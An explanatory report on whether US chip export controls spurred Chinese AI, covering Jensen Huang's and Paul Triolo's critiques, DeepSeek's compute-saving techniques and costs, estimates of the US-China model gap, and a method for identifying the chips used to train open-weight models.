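# Jensen Huang, DeepSeek and the claim that US chip export controls spurred Chinese AI

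## What Huang and other critics of the export controls claim

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips developers use to build and run most large AI models. Building a model from data (training) and running the finished model for users (inference) both require compute, the computing power available to a developer. Since October 2022, US export controls have banned some sales of advanced AI chips to China and required a government licence for others. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis (2023) quoted the rules' stated purpose, which was to "limit the PRC's ability to obtain advanced computing chips" and its ability to develop AI for uses contrary to US national security and foreign policy interests.

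DeepSeek is a small Chinese AI lab that became famous in January 2025. A month earlier it had reported training a model on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. That figure and the lab's low prices upset assumptions about what advanced AI costs, and technology shares plunged, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) recounts. On 20 January DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. Within a week DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025). R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its numerical parameters. Other developers soon trained their own models on its outputs, a practice called distillation.

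Critics of the controls took DeepSeek's success as evidence that the policy had failed, or had even helped China. The best known is Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Paul Triolo makes a broader case against the policy in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an essay from early 2026.

### How the rules changed

The October 2022 rules set performance thresholds, and Nvidia could still sell chips that fell below them. Its leading chip at the time, the Hopper-generation H100, was too powerful, so Nvidia designed a weakened version for China, the H800, as it had done with an older chip to make the A800. In October 2023 US officials changed the thresholds and blocked both the H800 and the A800. Chinese firms had by then bought them legally for a year, and Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee that Nvidia's sales in China that year exceeded $9 billion. For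 this reason Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, two policy analysts writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, date the real chip restrictions from October 2023. When DeepSeek became widely known, they thought it was too early to call the restrictions ineffective.

Nvidia weakened Hopper again to produce the H20. According to Triolo, officials later realised that the H20 was well suited to inference, which was becoming a larger part of AI work. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and should expect a refusal. Dyos (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* that Nvidia wrote down its inventory by $5.5 billion.

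Later in 2025 President Trump reopened H20 sales, but Chinese demand did not automatically resume. US officials had talked of keeping Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Beijing took this badly and, Triolo believes, probably told Chinese firms not to buy the chips. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would approve sales to vetted Chinese customers of the H200, a Hopper chip that Nvidia had not weakened. Kuo (2025) discussed the decision with Triolo on the Sinica podcast. The Commerce Department attached conditions in January 2026, and by late February it had not approved any H200 exports. Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, still needed a licence. In November 2026 the US government tightened the rules again.

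Any assessment of the export controls depends on when it was made. When Huang gave his in May 2025, the rules had been in force for about two and a half years, and during the first year Chinese labs could legally buy chips not far below the best.

### Huang's argument at Computex

Huang called the controls a failure at Computex, a trade fair in Taiwan, on 21 May 2025, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025) gives a partial transcript of the question session.

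Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from nearly 95 per cent at the start of the Biden administration to 50 per cent four years later, with Chinese technology making up the rest. Nvidia also had to sell weaker chips at lower prices, he said. Chinese researchers carried on with AI research, and used Chinese chips, "the second best", when they could not get enough of Nvidia's. He argued that China's chip companies were already talented and determined, and that the controls sped them up by giving them "the spirit, the energy, and the government support".

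The market share figures come from Nvidia, and they most directly measure how much share Nvidia lost. A company barred from selling its best products will lose share even if its rivals do not improve. The figures also start more than a year and a half before the first controls, so some of the fall may have other causes.

Research did continue, but that shows only that the controls did not stop it. Huang made the stronger claim that "nothing changed", arguing that a data centre can use two or four weaker chips in place of one good one, and that China has cheap power and plenty of land. This works if there are enough weaker chips to buy. In November 2024, Triolo reported in American Affairs' *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* that Huawei was struggling to make enough of its Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, partly because the controls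 limited what SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relied on, could produce. The phrase "second best" also implies a disadvantage, since developers who must use inferior chips spend more money or time, or get worse performance, unless they find some way to compensate.

Huang's claim that the controls energised Chinese companies depends on what would have happened without the controls. He came close to addressing this in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), recorded on the day of his Computex keynote. Asked whether the restrictions had spurred DeepSeek to do better work, he answered that there was "no question we spur them", but added that he had fully expected China "to be there every step of the way". If China would have reached the same point anyway, the controls did little harm by spurring it, though they may still have cost Nvidia a great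 deal.

DeepSeek played a smaller part in Huang's Computex argument than the later debate suggests. "DeepSeek was built on Nvidia," he said, and he called that a gift to his company. He argued that half of the world's AI researchers are in China, that they will build excellent models whatever Washington does, and that America should want them to build on American chips. This is an argument for selling to China, but it does not show that a Chinese lab can do without Nvidia. CSIS instead concluded from DeepSeek's use of Nvidia chips that the lab's success partly reflected failures in the earlier controls.

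Huang had been much less sure three months before Computex. When CNBC (2025) asked him on 26 February what DeepSeek showed about the controls, he said it was "hard to tell whether export control is effective". He said China's share of Nvidia's revenue had halved since the controls began, and that Huawei and others were competing hard, "export control and otherwise". He expected software engineers to find ways around weak hardware. But he also estimated that Nvidia's newest system generated text about 60 times as fast as the chips it could then ship to China, which suggests the controls were having some effect.

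Huang gave that cautious answer five weeks after R1's release, so the release does not explain why his view later hardened. The April licence requirement for the H20 came between the two statements and may be part of the reason, though Huang presented his conclusion as based on the evidence.

### Triolo's argument

Triolo is a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, where he leads work on technology policy, and an honorary fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. He first objects that nobody defined success. Triolo writes that the government did no cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 rules, and that former officials who say the controls slowed Chinese AI cannot say what slowed or what America gained. Chinese labs keep releasing better models, and American organisations use them. It is fair to ask the policy's defenders for these specifics, but the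 argument is weaker as evidence that no slowdown took place, because Chinese models could improve every month and still improve more slowly than they would have with unlimited chips.

He is more specific about the machines that make chips, which the October 2022 rules also restricted. In American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), he argues that without the controls, Chinese chip factories would have stayed reluctant to use inferior Chinese tools because they had to compete with the best foreign producers. The controls, he says, left them little choice and added "rocket fuel" to the efforts of Chinese toolmakers, who could now test and improve their products inside working factories. He predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese factory will probably be able to run with half of its tools made in China, which nobody would have thought possible in 2022. He concludes that the American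 strategy of squeezing China at technological choke points has failed. But he also writes that full freedom from American technology is "still quite distant" and that Huawei's Ascend chips suffer from low manufacturing yields, so a good part of each production run is unusable.

Triolo points to consequences of the controls that Huang did not mention at Computex. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences to export magnets and seven rare earth elements, which are used in cars and missile guidance systems. Triolo treats this as a response to the chip controls and expects the US government to spend many years and hundreds of billions of dollars replacing part of the supply.

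In Triolo's account, DeepSeek matters mainly for what it set off in China. He writes in American Affairs that the lab's V3 and R1 models raised the question of whether Chinese developers could get enough advanced chips. Beijing made AI an economic priority, and in February 2025 President Xi Jinping held a rare meeting with business leaders, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei. Chinese companies understood that they had to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. By this account, DeepSeek's success added to whatever push the controls gave Chinese chips. Triolo also says necessity made Chinese firms inventive. He cites designs that activate only part of a model at a time, and calculations at lower numerical precision, as ways to do more with limited compute.

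He would narrow the controls by letting American companies sell chips that have fallen behind the frontier, updating that threshold regularly as the frontier advances, and dropping the controls on memory chips and the tools that make them. Huang's case is about Nvidia's own products and the developers who use them, while Triolo's is more about chipmaking tools, Chinese retaliation and the way Washington writes its rules. A critic can accept one case without the other. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Huang for Stratechery, agreed that Nvidia should be free to sell in China, but thought it "precisely backwards" to restrict chips while letting China buy the equipment to make them.

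### What the critics stand to gain

Huang has a clear financial interest in looser controls. He told Stratechery that the H20 ban had forced Nvidia to give up $15 billion of sales, on top of the write-down, and he valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts* that the company dropped China from its forecasts in June 2025. Triolo's interest is less clear. Companies that trade with China would generally gain from looser rules and are natural customers for a consultancy such as his, but his essays name no clients. He also relies heavily on unnamed people in the chip industry, which loses sales because of the controls.

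Triolo has defended Huang against the charge of chasing profit. In a note to the American Affairs article, he writes that Huang's critics look at short-term share prices, while chip companies plan five to ten years ahead and need revenue to pay for research. This answers a charge of short-sightedness but doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since Nvidia also profits from a large research budget.

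But the conflict of interest does not mean that either man is wrong. Whether the controls made Chinese chipmakers grow faster depends on what customers, factories and officials in China did. A speaker's motive is a reason to look for independent figures and to ask what he left out, especially when outsiders cannot easily check a number, as with Nvidia's 95 per cent. Supporters of the controls have interests as well. Triolo points out that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, backs the controls, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs.

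### Three claims and three standards of failure

Much of the dispute comes from running together three claims:

- The controls did not slow Chinese AI.
- Scarcity of chips made Chinese developers more efficient.
- Lost access to Nvidia's chips built up Chinese chipmakers, by giving them customers and state support.

At Computex, Huang made the claim about chipmakers. His "nothing changed" amounts to saying that Chinese AI did not slow. John Villasenor made the efficiency claim most clearly in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), where he wrote that "Scarcity fosters innovation" and that the controls may be accelerating China's progress.

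Each of these claims can be true while the others are false. A lab may learn to get twice as much out of every chip and still fall behind if the controls leave it with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have had. According to a commentary in The Wire China, scarcity may encourage efficiency, but it also leaves developers with less room to experiment and to scale up what they discover. The controls may also help Chinese chipmakers but set back the AI labs, at least for some years, because the labs have to work with poorer hardware while the chipmakers learn.

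The word "failure" is just as vague. If it means that China still builds advanced AI, the controls have plainly failed. But their stated purpose was to limit China's access and development, and Triolo himself, in his 2024 American Affairs article, described slowing Chinese work on the most advanced models as a core justification for the policy. By that standard, the controls fail only if Chinese AI is about as advanced as it would have been without them, which a list of impressive Chinese models cannot establish.

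The controls might also slow China and still do the United States more harm than good. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* found that the restrictions had significantly affected China's chip industry, but that China was investing more in its own advanced chips and American firms were losing market share, and with it the revenue that funds their next generation of technology. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit depends partly on the period considered, since a delay to Chinese AI comes early and a stronger Chinese competitor comes later. It also depends on the value of a few years' lead in AI, about which supporters and critics of the controls differ widely. Huang's figures for lost sales are relevant to this overall balance, but they provide little evidence about whether Chinese AI slowed down.

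### Huang's position in December 2026

Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November 2026, and both houses of Congress then questioned him about diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers or countries barred from receiving them. According to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026), he often told the House on 1 December that he did not know or did not recall, though he had earlier been certain that Nvidia's chips were not reaching China illicitly. Two days later, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of spending years boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

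Huang's written statement for that hearing, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), neither repeats nor withdraws his claim that the controls failed. He still wants the world's AI infrastructure to run on American technology, and he defends open models. But he also writes that the government sets policy, that Nvidia's job is to comply fully, and that "export compliance is essential to protecting national security". He adds that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. That principle would allow sales of older chips to China, which is close to what Triolo proposes, but it also implies that Chinese developers should have less compute than American ones.

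## Did chip scarcity make DeepSeek more efficient?

### Why scarcity might help

John Villasenor wrote for Brookings that American labs with plenty of compute feel little pressure to use each chip well, because they can improve a model by adding more. DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not do this, he argued, so they worked on training methods that needed less compute. He expected China to benefit further once it makes leading chips of its own, because it will then have both the chips and the efficient methods. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and describes labs in rival countries as "adapting around hardware constraints rather than being inhibited by them", with DeepSeek as its example.

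John Hicks argued in 1932 that when one input to production becomes expensive relative to the others, firms look for inventions that use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation, and some historical evidence supports it. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars spurred the use of mechanised cotton spinning there, and that China's cuts to rare earth exports in 2010 spurred innovation in the industries that depended on rare earths.

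By this reasoning, controls that make compute scarce in China should lead Chinese labs to invent ways to save it. But Hicks's argument is about the direction of invention, and it does not imply that firms invent more in total or end up better off than if the input had stayed cheap. Villasenor's suggestion that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI depends on that stronger claim.

### What earlier controls did to Chinese firms

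Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 before it took effect. The researchers compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods dropped from the draft, before and after 2007. Both groups had bought sensitive goods, so the comparison is fairer than one with Chinese firms in general. However, officials chose what to drop partly by military relevance, so the split between the groups was not random.

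Relative to the comparison group, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent. Their spending on research and development rose by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before, though the initial number was tiny. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent.

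Some of these results are fragile. When the researchers matched firms more closely on their past size, growth and research, the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant. With another method and a much smaller sample, the rise in total patents was also not significant, but the rise in patents related to the restricted goods still was. The study does not show whether the patents made firms more productive.

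In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025), Hayakawa and Yang found that more recent controls had a different effect. They studied Chinese companies on Washington's Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence. Using data from 2015 to 2022, they found that the companies' research spending did not rise significantly and their total assets shrank. They think the falling assets may explain why earlier studies found more research relative to assets. Labour productivity rose gradually, which could mean that the sanctions pushed companies to cut costs.

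So export controls can induce innovation, but not reliably. Neither study covers AI labs. A manufacturer that loses an imported component can still do research, but an AI lab needs compute for the research itself.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek described its methods in detail, most usefully in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the hardware behind V3, which DeepSeek released in December 2024. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, chips do arithmetic with the model's parameters, fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips. The paper explains how the lab reduced all three.

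DeepSeek's V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token, whereas an ordinary "dense" model uses all of them. V3 divides much of each layer into 256 blocks called experts. A routing step picks eight of them for each token, and one further expert processes every token. In total, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense open-weight model from Meta.

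**Compressed attention memory.** A model uses all the earlier tokens to write the next one. It stores intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them, and in a long conversation these results can fill a chip's memory. V3 learns to compress the results into a much shorter list of numbers. It stores about 70 kilobytes per token, while Llama 3.1 405B stores 516. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that is about 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

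**8-bit arithmetic.** Labs usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 bits halves the memory each number takes and lets the chip calculate faster, but introduces rounding errors, especially when very large and very small values share one scale. To limit these errors, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale, using groups of 128 values for intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for parameters. In trials on two smaller models, the loss of accuracy compared with 16-bit training stayed below 0.25 per cent.

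**Communication.** DeepSeek spread V3 over 2,048 H800 chips, in servers of eight. Chips in the same server exchange data over Nvidia's NVLink connection, and servers exchange it over a slower network. To comply with the 2022 rules, Nvidia had cut the H800's NVLink speed from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek adapted in several ways:

- It avoided splitting single calculations across chips during training, because that needs constant traffic over NVLink.
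- It gave different chips different layers of the model, and scheduled the work so that a chip could calculate with one batch of data while another batch was in transit.
- It restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. Data for a server crossed the slow network once, and NVLink then passed it to the other chips there.

This had a price. During training, up to 20 of each chip's processing units handled communication and could not do the model's own arithmetic.

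DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict an extra token ahead. The prediction is right 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which makes text generation about 1.8 times as fast.

### Which techniques answer the controls

| Technique | Earlier work | Connection to the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google researchers used it in language models in 2017 | Saves compute on any chip |
| Compressed attention memory | DeepSeek introduced it in V2 in 2024, after others had found simpler ways to shrink the store | Saves memory, which Nvidia did not cut in the H800 |
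| 8-bit training | Nvidia already offered software for it, but no large open model had used it | Works on any Hopper chip, including the H100 |
| Guessing extra tokens | DeepSeek adapted published work by Meta researchers | Speeds up any chip |
| Not splitting single calculations | Other ways of dividing a model already existed | Directly answers the slower NVLink |
| Scheduling and restricted routing | Overlapping calculation with communication was common practice | Partly answers the slower NVLink |

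The H800's restrictions explain little of this list. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia reduced the chip's NVLink speed and its 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses, but left the arithmetic that matters for AI as fast as the H100's. The restricted routing would make sense even on H100s, because the network between servers is the bottleneck with either chip. That network carries 50 gigabytes a second in each direction for each chip, against 200 for the H800's NVLink and 450 for the H100's.

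The techniques that compensate for the slower NVLink mostly recover performance lost to the controls. They show that DeepSeek's engineers were very good, but a lab with H100s would not have needed all of these techniques. A workaround supports the claim that scarcity accelerated DeepSeek only if it left the lab better off than it would have been with H100s.

The controls could also have pushed DeepSeek toward efficiency by limiting how many chips it had. Its network design could connect 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints", which they do not name, kept the cluster to just over two thousand. If DeepSeek was short of chips, it may have needed techniques such as mixture of experts more urgently than other labs did, even though any lab would like them.

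But the paper suggests that money was scarce too. It describes the "exorbitant costs" of huge clusters as a barrier for smaller teams, and mentions the French startup Mistral as another company in DeepSeek's position. It lists Alibaba and ByteDance, which face the same export controls, alongside Google and Meta as owners of clusters with tens of thousands of chips or more. DeepSeek's network design cost about $4,400 per connection, compared with about $7,500 for a conventional three-layer network, and a small French lab would want that saving just as much.

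### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. It assumed a rental price of $2:

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

2,788,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

Most of this went to pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes DeepSeek's figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.664 million GPU-hours. Later stages took the other 124,000.

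The figure covers one successful training run. It leaves out earlier research and test runs, salaries, data, the cost of serving users and the further training that produced R1. It also uses a rental price for the chips instead of what DeepSeek paid for them. Interconnects cautions that the size of DeepSeek's compute figures matters to the story the company tells about itself. None of this makes the figure false, but it isn't comparable to an American company's total research budget.

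A fairer comparison is with the training run for Llama 3.1 405B. InfoQ (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison as saying that it took 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as V3. Llama needed nearly ten times as much arithmetic per token, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. Most of the difference therefore comes from V3's use of mixture of experts, which predates the controls. DeepSeek's work on communication still mattered, because routing tokens between experts creates a lot of traffic that could easily have cancelled out the saving.

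### Was scarcity the cause?

American labs were also becoming more efficient. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, writing for RAND, cite an estimate that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months for 12 years. At this rate, the compute needed would have fallen by about a third in the five months between Llama 3.1 and V3. The actual drop was much larger, though Meta had chosen a dense design for Llama. DeepSeek was clearly more efficient than Meta, but it is much harder to know whether it was more efficient than OpenAI or Google, because the leading closed labs do not publish their training hours.

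The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) made a more direct comparison, at least for running models, when it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro against GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 per cent more. These figures reflect the prices developers charge, which may differ from what the models cost to run. Still, OpenAI had far more compute than DeepSeek and produced a model that was nearly as cheap, which counts somewhat against the view that abundant compute makes labs wasteful.

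Chinese labs seem to have kept working on efficiency. A later Brookings article on American and Chinese AI strategies describes a DeepSeek method that reduces the computation that attention requires, which Z.ai, another Chinese lab, has adopted. Moonshot has its own method for handling very long texts, and Alibaba has pushed compression down to 4 bits. Hicks would predict this pattern. It fits better with the claim that scarcity affects what Chinese labs work on than with the claim that it helps them progress faster overall.

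Scarcity also limits research. Zhao and colleagues write that thorough comparisons on full-scale models were too expensive, so DeepSeek tested each technique on small models, tuned it briefly at a larger scale and then combined them all in a single full run. Other labs do some of this too, but a lab with more chips can run more of its tests at full size. It can also use DeepSeek's published methods on its own larger clusters, as Lin and Heim point out. Efficiency therefore helps most with catching up. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security told The Cipher Brief that reaching any given level of ability takes less compute over time, while pushing the frontier takes more.

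Lin and Heim also argue that if having less compute produced better innovation, startups with few chips would lead the field, and they do not. This refutes the claim that less compute is always better, but Villasenor did not make that claim. DeepSeek had a strong research team and thousands of chips, and mild scarcity may help a lab like that even if severe scarcity would cripple it. But anyone who takes this view has to say how much scarcity is useful, and cannot assume that tighter controls would produce more labs like DeepSeek.

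DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described "the embargo on high-end chips" as the company's main constraint, according to RAND. A constraint can hurt a company and still push it to economise, so Liang's remark is compatible with Villasenor's account of DeepSeek's methods. The remark is hard to reconcile with Chatham House's view that hardware limits do not inhibit such labs. Liang has some reason to blame American rules for his company's difficulties, but he knows better than outsiders what DeepSeek would have done with more chips.

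Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek's network limits a model like V3 to about 67 tokens a second for each user, because chips have to wait for data from one another. A Blackwell system with much faster connections would raise the limit to about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical, and real systems fall short of them, but software alone is unlikely to close an 18-fold difference.

### Distillation as another explanation

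Chinese models may also be good for their cost because they were trained on the output of American ones. This technique, called distillation, saves a developer much of the work of finding good answers independently. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' output, partly to offset the chip controls. This could make the controls less effective, according to Deccan Chronicle's reprint (2026), because Chinese developers can build on the abilities of American models.

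V3's low compute per token and small attention memory come from the model's design, not from distillation. Distillation could partly explain how well a Chinese model performs after a cheap training run. The Reuters evidence is about Chinese developers in general and does not establish how much V3 benefited from American models.

If distillation matters a great deal, Chinese labs would still be responding to a chip shortage, but by training on the outputs of models from labs that had plenty of chips. That strategy depends on American companies staying ahead and leaving their models accessible.

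### How far behind are Chinese models?

If the controls had a large effect in either direction, it might show up in the gap between the best Chinese and American models. Researchers measure that gap in different ways and get different answers.

In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best publicly released American models. To compare models tested on different tasks, CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. The tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of about two months. V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on each of three public mathematics tests, but on a private programming test it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can tune a model to public tests, so the private result deserves more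 weight. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

The gap then seems to have narrowed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. For cyber skills, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (reported in Import AI, 2026).

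Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed in July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat leading American models in a ranking for designing web pages and other interfaces. But it did much worse than American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. K3's lead in interface design is therefore a poor measure of the overall gap between Chinese and American models.

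Other analysts compare scores instead of release dates. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent by October. Score gaps shrink when both countries' models approach full marks, so a 3 per cent gap does not mean that Chinese labs are almost level.

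Even a perfect measurement of the gap between Chinese and American labs would not settle how the controls affected it, because nobody knows what the gap would have been without them. Suppose Chinese labs are six months behind. The controls set them back four months if they would otherwise have been two months behind, but scarcity helped them if they would otherwise have been eight months behind. The gap also reflects distillation, Chinese talent and how fast American labs are moving.

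Events in November 2026 offer a more direct but imperfect test. Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad while OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the two together were delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5, so the delay cannot be attributed to chips alone. A forecast from Moonshot better isolates the effect of chips because it compares the same lab with and without overseas compute. The company usually releases a major model every six months but expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot therefore expects scarcity to slow it down, though this is one company's forecast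 about a complete cut-off, and it may have reasons to exaggerate.

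## Was DeepSeek a one-off built on stockpiled Nvidia chips?

One reply to Huang and Triolo is that DeepSeek was a special case, an unusually strong lab that bought its Nvidia chips before export controls blocked their sale. If so, its success is poor evidence of how Chinese labs in general fare under the controls.

The reply combines two independent claims, that DeepSeek was a one-off and that it was built on stockpiled Nvidia chips. CSIS makes the claim about the chips, attributing much of DeepSeek's success to "the lagging impact of the flawed first package" of AI chip controls, from October 2022. It also describes advantages that few other Chinese labs had, though it does not call DeepSeek a one-off.

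### What chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to trade. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced available, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. According to CSIS, only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them large technology firms. Chinese companies could buy A100s legally until October 2022.

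The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek says it used for V3 were also legal to buy at first. US government sources told CSIS that they had expected the 2022 rules to leave China with nothing better than the V100, a chip from 2017, because designing a new chip for China would normally take years. They did not realise that Nvidia could slow the connections on finished A100s by blowing small fuses inside them. The H800 needed only a little more engineering. Officials knew by December 2022 that the policy was not working, ten months before they changed it.

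Outside estimates of DeepSeek's total holdings are much larger. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 Hopper chips as well as the A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

| Chip | SemiAnalysis's estimate, early 2025 | Legal to sell to China? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Until October 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | Until October 2023 |
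| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, at the time of the estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | Never |

If these figures are right, only a third of the chips were the kind of old stock that the reply depends on. Half were H20s, which DeepSeek could still buy legally. The H100s would suggest a breach of the controls, so DeepSeek would have good reason to hide them. Some Chinese media reported that it trained R1 on H100s.

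For V3, though, the stockpile claim holds up fairly well. Ben Thompson has pointed out that the model's engineering suits the H800's slow connections. DeepSeek released the model 14 months after legal H800 sales ended.

In a December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek said it planned to use more compute for pre-training. Tom's Hardware took limited pre-training compute to be the lab's main bottleneck against models such as Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. That month, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that the lab was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. Nvidia dismissed reports of smuggling as far-fetched.

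### Other Chinese labs caught up

CSIS described DeepSeek as the first Chinese lab to make breakthroughs at or near the frontier of AI research. It partly credited High-Flyer, a trading firm, because such firms obsess over fast, efficient data centres and pay well for engineers who can build them. In early 2025 it was reasonable to think other Chinese labs would struggle to follow.

Other Chinese labs did follow DeepSeek. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) came out in July, and MiniMax released M2 in October. In 2026 the same companies released several more models each. Moonshot released K2.5 in January, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November. MiniMax released M2.7 in April and M3 in June, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November, as Chan (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits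 from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

Some of these models matched or beat DeepSeek's. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was closer to the American frontier than DeepSeek's V4 Pro was. So DeepSeek was early and influential, but not a one-off.

The other labs' success isn't fully independent of DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek published its methods and Z.ai adopted at least one of them. But any Chinese lab can read DeepSeek's papers, which makes its success even less likely to remain a one-off.

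A list of releases doesn't show which chips the labs used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found no public indication of which chips were used to train more than 40 per cent of them. Among developers that did disclose their chips, Nvidia dominated in both China and the United States.

### Reading the chip from the model

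On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented a way to identify chips from the published parameters of open-weight models.

Before training starts, software gives every parameter a starting value. The values look random, but a formula generates them from a number called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same values. The chip splits this job among many threads, which are calculations that run side by side, and each thread fills in parameters at regular intervals. For a large model, the number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has:

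Hopper (H100, H200, H800): 132 cores × 2,048 = 270,336 threads

Blackwell (B200, B300): 148 cores × 2,048 = 303,104 threads

Blackwell (GB200, GB300): 152 cores × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

In simplified form, the first thread fills parameter 1 and then parameter 270,337 on a Hopper chip, but parameter 1 and then parameter 303,105 on a B200. The same seed therefore puts the same numbers into different parameters on different chips.

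Training changes most parameters a great deal, but even these keep a faint statistical link to their starting values. Others barely change, such as those for tokens that never appear in the training text. The researchers tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, picked the one that best matched each model, and tested it on parameters they had left out of the search.

With that many attempts, some good matches will occur by chance. The researchers calculated that the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. For the six models they matched to Blackwell, the strongest result for each ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. They also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed the hardware, and the results matched the disclosures every time.

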